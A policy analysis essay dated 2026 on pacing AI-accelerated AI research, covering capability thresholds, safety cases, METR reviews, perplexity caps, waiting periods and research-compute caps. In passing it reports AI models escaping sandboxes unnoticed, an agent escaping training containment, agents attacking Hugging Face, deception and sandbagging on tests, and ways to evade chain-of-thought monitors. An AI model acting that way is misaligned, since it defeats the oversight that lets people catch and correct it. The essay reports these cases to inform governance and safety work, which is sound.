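Leading developers have tried to decide in advance what they must do when tests reveal a dangerous ability. They set capability thresholds, which specify the safeguards required if a model has a given ability. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company must have filters that block such requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. The company can agree to costly safeguards while they are still hypothetical, and it pays for them only if the ability appears.

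The safeguards that a capability threshold triggers can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

### From public release back to training

A threshold that applies at public release makes sense for weapons capabilities, because the danger comes mainly from users. For AI research capabilities, the most important users are the developer's own staff. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Of the 20 who gave a clear view of what companies would do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a full public release.

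A company can require safety checks earlier, either before internal deployment or at the training stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers "Model 2", which the company has no plans to release, and describes a review before internal deployment.

An earlier gate can prevent more harm, but the company has less evidence to base it on. Before training, the company has to extrapolate from smaller models, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If the gate comes after training but before internal deployment, the company can test the finished model, but by then the model could be stolen.

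### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In 2025 the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The threshold is now based on the speed of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes it as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It applies whether Anthropic has observed the doubling or only expects it.

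Anthropic's position changed quickly. In August 2026, it still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence than before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, explains that the company's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. On November 2, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned share sale, warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published its estimate of a twofold speed-up.

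On November 9 Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on observations of current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

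The decision therefore rested on the "expects" part of the rule. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up was too uncertain to settle whether the pace had doubled. If the rule counts only the roughly 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, the speed-up is about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) and Anthropic is still below the threshold. A company needs the "expects" part because it could be well past the threshold before it had an unambiguous measurement. But an expectation is a judgement, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that the company should have reached it sooner.

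Anthropic's next obligations are much less definite. It named no new safeguard in the sentence announcing that it had met the threshold. Its 2025 policy required stronger protection for the weights of a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic now argues its case in periodic Risk Reports, so its main duty appears to be justifying why it should continue.

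Anthropic seems unlikely to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as committing the company to embedded evaluators, but to slowing down only if the rest of the industry does. On this reading, the filing also makes closing the research loop the core of its business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails. Crossing the threshold is therefore both a safety warning and a sign that the plan is working.

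### The matching thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also each set thresholds for AI research at two levels. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the version of each.

| Framework | Lower level | Higher level | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Strengthen security at the lower level; at the higher level, halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
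| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Strengthen security, and review a safety case before release and before large-scale internal deployment |

The same facts could put one company over its threshold and leave another well below its own. A twofold speed-up is roughly Anthropic's threshold, but it is far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's higher level. Under Google DeepMind's wording, people could argue about whether a doubling is "substantial". OpenAI's higher level has the clearest consequence, but a company could automate much of its research before reaching it.

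Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argues that such commitments should become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the bars. (Governments' power to block training is a separate legal question.)

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers share a set of limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

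Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes proposed limits on AI capability that can loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable. Under the proposal, a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

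Pachocki's reasoning for that choice is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, so developers have to watch what it does. OpenAI does this mainly by reading the chain of thought, and Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck on AI progress. If monitoring fails, the evidence for most other safety claims also weakens, so it is sensible to test monitoring first.

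A monitorability test might measure what share of planted acts of sabotage a monitor catches. If the rule required 95%, a model like Mythos 5.2 would fail badly in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, where it escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. It might pass in a stronger sandbox, so the rule would have to specify the environment, the monitor and the task, which the proposal does not yet do. Constantin notes that the proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

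### Perplexity as a measure of progress

OpenAI wants to measure progress with perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. For each token, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

Log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

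Perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in the next. The two terms are 0.69 and 1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 2.8 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely options.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, although they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The right-hand column below assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

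| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI has already trained models that score below 0.8, and its scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The 0.68–0.70 range is a forecast of when new abilities may appear, not a limit Pachocki proposes, and neither OpenAI text sets a numerical limit.

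Perplexity has a large gap as a measure because chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower it, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though models became far more useful through reasoning and other training after the prediction stage. A cap on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Scores also depend on the test data and on how each developer divides text into tokens, so companies could not compare scores without a common method. OpenAI concedes that it had little test text that its models had not seen.

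In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, especially if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into other methods.

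Even so, perplexity may suit a limit based on monitorability better than these objections suggest. It measures the strength of the base model, and stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors can see it. A limit on perplexity would therefore mostly restrict the abilities that are hardest to monitor. Developers would still need other tests, because a model can also learn to control what it writes.

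### A safety case for using a new model in AI research

When a model passes a threshold, its developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough, usually with a safety case. Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to use it to run experiments for the next one. The top-level claim of its safety case is that this use is very unlikely to lead to catastrophe. The table breaks that claim into parts, using a structure adapted from Anthropic's August report.

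| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no strong hidden abilities | Tests of its abilities, including training meant to bring out its best performance | It may hold back when it recognises a test |
| It has no severe fault that affects all its behaviour | Experience with earlier models, a review of its training and an alignment assessment | The new model may differ sharply from earlier ones |
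| Faults that appear only in some settings would do little harm | Varied tests and records of early use | The dangerous setting may be one that nobody tried |
| If the model misbehaved, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Monitoring, sandboxes, code review and automatic blocking | Harm could build up slowly from work that looks ordinary |

The last doubt is especially important in AI research. A model could do slightly poor work on many safety experiments, making its successor less safe even though no single result looks wrong. Anthropic calls this "diffuse sandbagging" and treats it separately from other threats, because blocking one dangerous action would not prevent it.

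Suppose, hypothetically, that the company estimates a 3% chance of a severe hidden fault and a 60% chance that its safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophe. The remaining risk is 3% × 40%, or 1.2%, so the model would pass if the company had set a ceiling of 2%. But if the model often recognises tests, the alignment assessment deserves less weight. If the company therefore raises its estimate of a hidden fault to 10%, the remaining risk rises to 4% and the model fails, so the decision can depend on how much weight one kind of evidence is given.

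The company can grant partial approval, for example by letting the model run small experiments in a sandbox but barring it from changing evaluations or training methods. The safety case should also list what would reopen the decision, such as a monitor missing too many planted faults, and should expire when the next model arrives.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed the report's argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

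Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

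Relying on a model's limited ability is a serious problem for a safety case in a self-improving loop. Limited ability can be a good reason to trust today's model, but it becomes a weaker reason with each successor, because the loop is meant to produce more capable models. The other parts of the case would have to become stronger at least as quickly as this one weakens.

METR had also criticized an earlier case about automated research. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models such as Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By November, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. On both subjects, METR doubted the quality of the argument more than the risk rating.

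Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmarks. An auditor can check that a company followed its procedure without learning much about whether the model is safe.

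### Would a safety case stop anything in time?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that developers should not rely on safety cases to decide when to slow down. The essay is about rules that require a company to convince outside auditors with a safety case before it deploys a model, and to halt development if it can't.

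Part of Westover's objection would apply even if the auditors were never wrong. Thieves could steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model, even if the company never deployed one. Waiting to stop until danger is close is also risky, because the measures for stopping may work less well than expected. Rivals and other governments would find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a slowdown today, and a late stop may leave too little time to reach an international agreement. Companies might also avoid running tests that could reveal bad behaviour.

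Westover also expects real auditors to be wrong fairly often. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe, so the decision will depend on judgement, made under strong commercial and political pressure to continue. Companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover would rather impose fixed restraints now, such as a delay before new models are allowed to work on AI research, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

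In the best defence of safety cases, a company would make one earlier, before internal deployment or the next large training run, and leave a margin for error. That would deal with much of the cliff problem. If nobody can make a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer should block the model. Pressure could lead auditors to approve it anyway, but the same pressure could lead a government to shorten a fixed delay.

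Pachocki offers another reason to keep using them. Much of OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring came from work on more capable systems, so developers may have to build their safety cases as they learn from each model. A fixed delay gives developers more time, but its length doesn't depend on how well they understand the model.

Westover is still right that safety cases are too weak to be the only safeguard for now, and METR's reviews support that. A more cautious arrangement would make slow development the default and require a strong safety case from any company that wanted to go faster. The auditors would still face pressure to approve exceptions, but disagreement among them would keep development slow rather than favour the company, as it does now.

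### Whether red lines can be precise

Westover worries that the standard for a good safety case will be too vague to write down. Precise thresholds have the opposite problem. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three universities, who disagreed about which red lines should trigger a government response. Bodkin and colleagues report that one of them said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

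One milestone that the interviewees suggested was top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is easy to verify, and models have since reached it, but a system can solve competition problems without being able to run a research programme. Another was an AI system that trains and deploys a new model by itself. This is closer to the real concern, but people could argue about how much human help would disqualify it.

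Many interviewees wanted to track the length of task that an agent can complete on its own, measured by how long the task takes a person. Field reports that this length has doubled about every six months since 2019. Task length is a better red line than an exam score because it has no maximum. However, it is becoming harder to measure, since few test sets contain enough tasks that take people several days.

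The study is less clear about how urgent the researchers thought the problem was. In Field's summary, 20 of the 25 researchers ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, whereas Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart in the paper, count 14 who considered it a serious or primary risk. Sixteen expressed some doubt about whether improvements would compound.

They did all agree that governments need to see more of what happens inside the companies and have more capacity to respond. That suggests using precise thresholds to start an investigation, and leaving the decision to halt to people who can weigh all the evidence. For example, a task-length threshold could require a company to report a model and submit a safety case. A false alarm would then require some time and paperwork, which makes a low threshold practical.

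### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that a safety check can stop a release despite commercial pressure. Nobody outside the company had ordered it to shelve the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

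Shelving the product may have been a fairly small sacrifice. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade. OpenAI could also still use the model behind the shelved product internally.

OpenAI says that in September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its reinforcement learning after a series of incidents. These decisions show that a large developer can interrupt training, which is much harder than delaying a launch. But OpenAI paused in response to an incident, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to trigger action before one happens.

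OpenAI made further progress that autumn despite the pause. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity scores it published in November show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased model. The pause may still have been useful, since the company may have fixed the sandbox before it resumed. But OpenAI decided by itself both to pause and to resume, and no outside auditor could have overruled it if it had chosen to carry on.

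## Waiting periods and limits on research compute

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. Its supporters want to start before anything goes wrong, whereas a safety case slows development only if the case fails, and OpenAI paused in September after an agent had already escaped. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier ..." (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

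Two kinds of rule would slow the loop directly. A waiting period keeps each new model out of AI research for a fixed time after training. A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to making models more capable.

### Anthropic's trial and the longer wait it wants

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

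Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under this limit, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

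Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the text quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

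The commitment covers only one use of the model. During the 14 days, Anthropic can still test the model and use it for safety research that isn't meant to improve capabilities. The quoted wording would also let the company sell it to customers.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model has slipped to January and that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according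 to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Neither step stops Anthropic from using its existing models for research.

### Which models have to wait

Both versions of the rule depend on a judgement about capability. "Significantly greater" and "advances the frontier" are open to interpretation, so a company that improves its models in small steps could argue that no single step qualifies.

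Suppose an update has to wait only if it improves a model by at least five points on some capability index, and a company's monthly updates each add two points. No update would have to wait, although the model would gain 24 points in a year. As with small safety losses that add up, the solution is to compare each update with the best model that has already completed its wait. The third update would then be six points ahead and would have to wait.

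A California bill introduced in December, SB 27, avoids the judgement by starting the waiting period when a model's weights last changed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that until the period ends, a large developer could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. This rule is much harder to evade through small updates, but a company that retrained a model to fix a safety fault on day 59 of a 60-day wait would have to start the wait again.

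elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, offer a definition that could avoid this. They call the wait a "deployment lag", and would let a company do AI research only with models of a certain age, or with models no more capable than those it had trained by then. A repaired model could qualify under the second test if the repair had not made it more capable.

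Better tools or saved strategies can make an agent more capable without changing its weights, so a waiting period tied to the weights would not cover these gains. A company could also avoid the wait by having the new model write training data for an older one, which would then do the research. SB 27 partly addresses this by barring the use of output from a model still in its waiting period to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes.

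Outsourcing is harder to prevent. If the new model is on sale, a startup can use it for AI research from the first day, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer.

### What the wait is for

Waiting periods and compute limits are mainly meant to let people examine a model before it influences its successor. In September, Amodei wrote that pacing should give companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and let outside evaluators confirm that they had. Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers had little to learn from models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents, but described today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

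Fourteen days is enough to run existing alignment tests, read some of the transcripts that monitors flag and let staff try the model on other work, but it is short for a deeper investigation. METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took 77 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one or the trial. A wait would also do more good if the company had to complete particular tests before it ended, and if a bad result extended it. Otherwise the company could let the time run out.

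In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They argue that such a long wait would also delay the point at which the models doing the research could sabotage it or align the next model to themselves. People would have those months to find the models' faults.

### How much a wait could slow the loop

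Suppose each generation of models takes T days, and the company must then wait w days before using the new model for research. If the company made no progress during the wait, each generation would take T + w days, and the pace would fall to T/(T + w) of its former rate. The table uses Anthropic's 14 days and the middle of Amodei's range, 75 days.

| Time per generation without a wait | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 75-day wait |
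|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 71% |
| 90 days | 87% | 55% |
| 30 days | 68% | 29% |

The same wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one, which is a useful property if automation shortens each generation.

The slowdown would be smaller than this if older models kept working during the wait. If research goes 30% faster with the new model than with the old one, the old model does in a 14-day wait what the new one could have done in 10.8 days (14 ÷ 1.3), so the company loses about 3 days. In a 75-day wait, it loses about 17. If each generation takes 90 days, the pace falls to 97% of its former rate with the shorter wait and 84% with the longer one, compared with 87% and 55% if research stopped during the wait. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the losses would rise to 7 and 37.5 days. A wait therefore delays research more when AI does more of the work.

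Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the trial is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that people have six more generations of Claude before they lose the ability to stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by 84 days, but only if no progress happened during them. If older models kept working during the waits and each generation brought a 30% gain, the delay would be about 19 days.

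The arithmetic is a strong objection to treating the trial as protection. Anthropic calls it a "first small step", though, and Lifland, who also wants far more, sees some value in practising the technique. Häggström's other complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. A company on course to destroy the world, Häggström argues, should take any chance to delay that outcome, unconditionally. (How rivals would respond is a separate question.)

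### Moving computing power away from research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has a plan that limits an input to research instead of the tools that researchers use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose regularly how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor to verify the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from capabilities research to other uses. An illustrative company might change its allocation like this:

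| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research would lose 70% of its computing power. Most of that would go to customers, who would get 2.7 times as much as before, and other research would get nearly three times as much. The company would keep all its chips and could earn money from more of them, which makes the plan easier to accept than an order to switch chips off.

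If the company later trains on its conversations with customers, the plan counts the computing power used to serve those customers as partly devoted to capabilities.

### How an auditor would check the figures

Dean and Larsen's web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) gives a more detailed version of the plan, in which the company first logs everything that runs on its chips. If a researcher runs an experiment on 1,000 chips for four days, the log shows 96,000 chip-hours, the type of chip, the person responsible, and the code and data. It also links to any agent that started the experiment and any jobs that the experiment started.

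The company then converts different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, because a new chip can do as much computing in an hour as an old one does in several. SB 27 would let each developer choose how to measure its computing operations, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could pick the method that made its research share look smallest.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. If the 96,000-hour experiment compared two training recipes, it would count as capabilities research. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its compute allocation, its methods, an estimate of its errors and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. It would choose these projects at random, with probability proportional to their size, and an outside auditor would verify the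 disclosure.

Random selection is good at exposing large-scale mislabelling. If 10% of the computing power in that group really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9^30). If the share were 2%, the chance would fall to 45% for one disclosure, but a company that continued mislabelling at that rate all year would almost certainly have a mislabelled project selected. The auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description.

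Dean and Larsen concede that this basic system would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat. A company could run research on outside computers that never appear in its log, or describe capabilities research as something else. Staff could also do either without telling the company's leaders. Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, an auditor could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 19% for capabilities research might be using 25%, or about a third more. Idle chips need checking for the same reason, since the 7% of computing power that is idle in the example equals more than a third of the amount permitted for research.

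Enforcing a waiting period requires much of the same verification. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could obey the rule on the computers its auditors watch and break it on others. With complete logs, an auditor could look up which model had worked on an experiment and check whether that model had finished its waiting period.

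### Work that serves both safety and capability

Safety research that also makes models more useful is the hardest to classify. Training an agent not to cheat on its tasks, for example, makes it both safer and a better programmer. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

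The strict rule is harder for companies to evade, but it could hold back valuable safety work. A project to stop agents from cheating would compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 19%, and a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals might not choose it. A looser rule would let companies relabel much of their capabilities research as safety work, since better monitoring, more reliable agents and more accurate answers are all somewhat related to safety.

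The group's August proposal would instead require a company to use at least, say, 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors could then check whether the work had been published, and would not have to judge how much it improved capabilities. The company would also have less reason to hide a valuable capabilities project in the safety share, because competitors could read the results.

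Publication suits much alignment research, but it is a poor fit for work on topics such as how a model might help someone make a weapon. If the exceptions for such work grew to cover most security research, auditors would again have to judge each project's purpose.

### Comparing the estimated delays

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure. "Full research automation" here means an AI as good at AI research as the best human researchers.

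| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | Full research automation |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | Full research automation |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Research cap of 15% | About 1 year | Intelligence explosion |

Lifland took the first three figures from the group's forecasting model, and they are medians from wide ranges. The figure for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The 14-day figure assumes that the company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Larsen and Dean call the last figure a rough estimate. It is for a 15% cap starting in January 2027, which is somewhat stricter than the 19% in their example. The milestones also differ, so the table allows only a rough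 comparison of the measures.

In both waiting-period estimates, the total delay is about as long as a single wait, whereas Häggström's calculation adds the full wait to every generation. The wait has a larger effect later, when AI is doing more of the research. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks.

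The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. When training starts, the company can use six more weeks of improvements, which make up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view can be consistent with the model's result, since six weeks may lose Anthropic sales and give it useful time to protect its AI's weights while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

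These estimates depend heavily on how soon the group expects automation. One member's median forecast for full research automation is May 2027, and that member's co-authors on the SB 27 analysis expect it later that year. If they are right, a rule that starts in January has only months to work. If automation is further away, the same rule would apply to more generations of models and could cause a different delay.

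Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By that standard, a two-month delay is far too short, so much depends on whether the agency would extend it. A 15% cap would provide a year, the low end of Amodei's range. Lifland nevertheless disagrees with Amodei about how promising caps are compared with blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

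### Why research compute matters

A simple model shows why a cap might have a much larger effect than a short wait. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. Cutting the research share from 64% to 19% leaves about 30% of the original computing power for research. If labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 58% of its former rate (0.30^0.45). But AI systems that do research need computing power too. If labour also fell to 30%, progress would fall to 30% of its former rate. The actual rate would probably lie between these two, depending on how much of the work people did and how the company divided its remaining computing power.

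The cap limits research to a share of a company's computing power, so the amount available for research still grows as the company buys more chips. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, 19% of it would match the original 64% after about 21 months. A regulator that wanted to keep progress slow would have to keep lowering the cap. This is one reason to combine a cap with a waiting period. elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better, but that the best policy would use both, with the cap slowing research immediately and the waiting period providing longer-term benefits.

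Tadepalli also argues that METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's recent acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting this extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If so, limiting experiments could slow progress considerably even when companies have very capable AI researchers.

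Rules that exempt small models become less effective as algorithms improve. SB 27's cap and waiting period would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Amodei estimates that algorithms at a single company become four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues suspect that a new model below the limit could already outperform the larger, older models that companies could use after waiting several months. Companies could then do their research with exempt models. The group recommends removing or revising the exemption.

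In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. But the model excludes the possibility that software improvements alone could set off runaway progress, which is one of the main reasons to worry about recursive self-improvement. The result is therefore a better guide to gradual progress than to an intelligence explosion.

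### What slowing down would cost

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A two-month delay in finding a cure could mean two more months of deaths from that disease. Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of such delays and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

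The argument against delay depends mainly on whether the extra time would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would deprive humanity of 100 years of AI's benefits. Delaying those benefits by one year would then be worthwhile, on average, if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. This calculation treats benefits to different people as interchangeable, so it doesn't capture the loss to someone who dies during that year.

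The two measures would also preserve most current benefits. Companies could sell a new model during the waiting period before they used it in their own research, and a cap on research compute would leave more computing power for customers. The main drawback for customers is that better models would arrive later.

Doing more safety research might achieve much of the same reduction in risk without slowing progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same change reduces it to 14%. In both cases, the best policy Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one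 more percentage point.

This challenges Larsen and Dean's example, in which most of the freed computing power would go to customers. But Gan's model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so we can learn little from it about a long slowdown. It also depends on an assumption about how much safety knowledge a given amount of computing power will produce. The experiments with automated safety researchers suggest that more computing power helps most when a test can score the result. If the hard problems mainly need human judgement, extra time would be worth more than the model implies.

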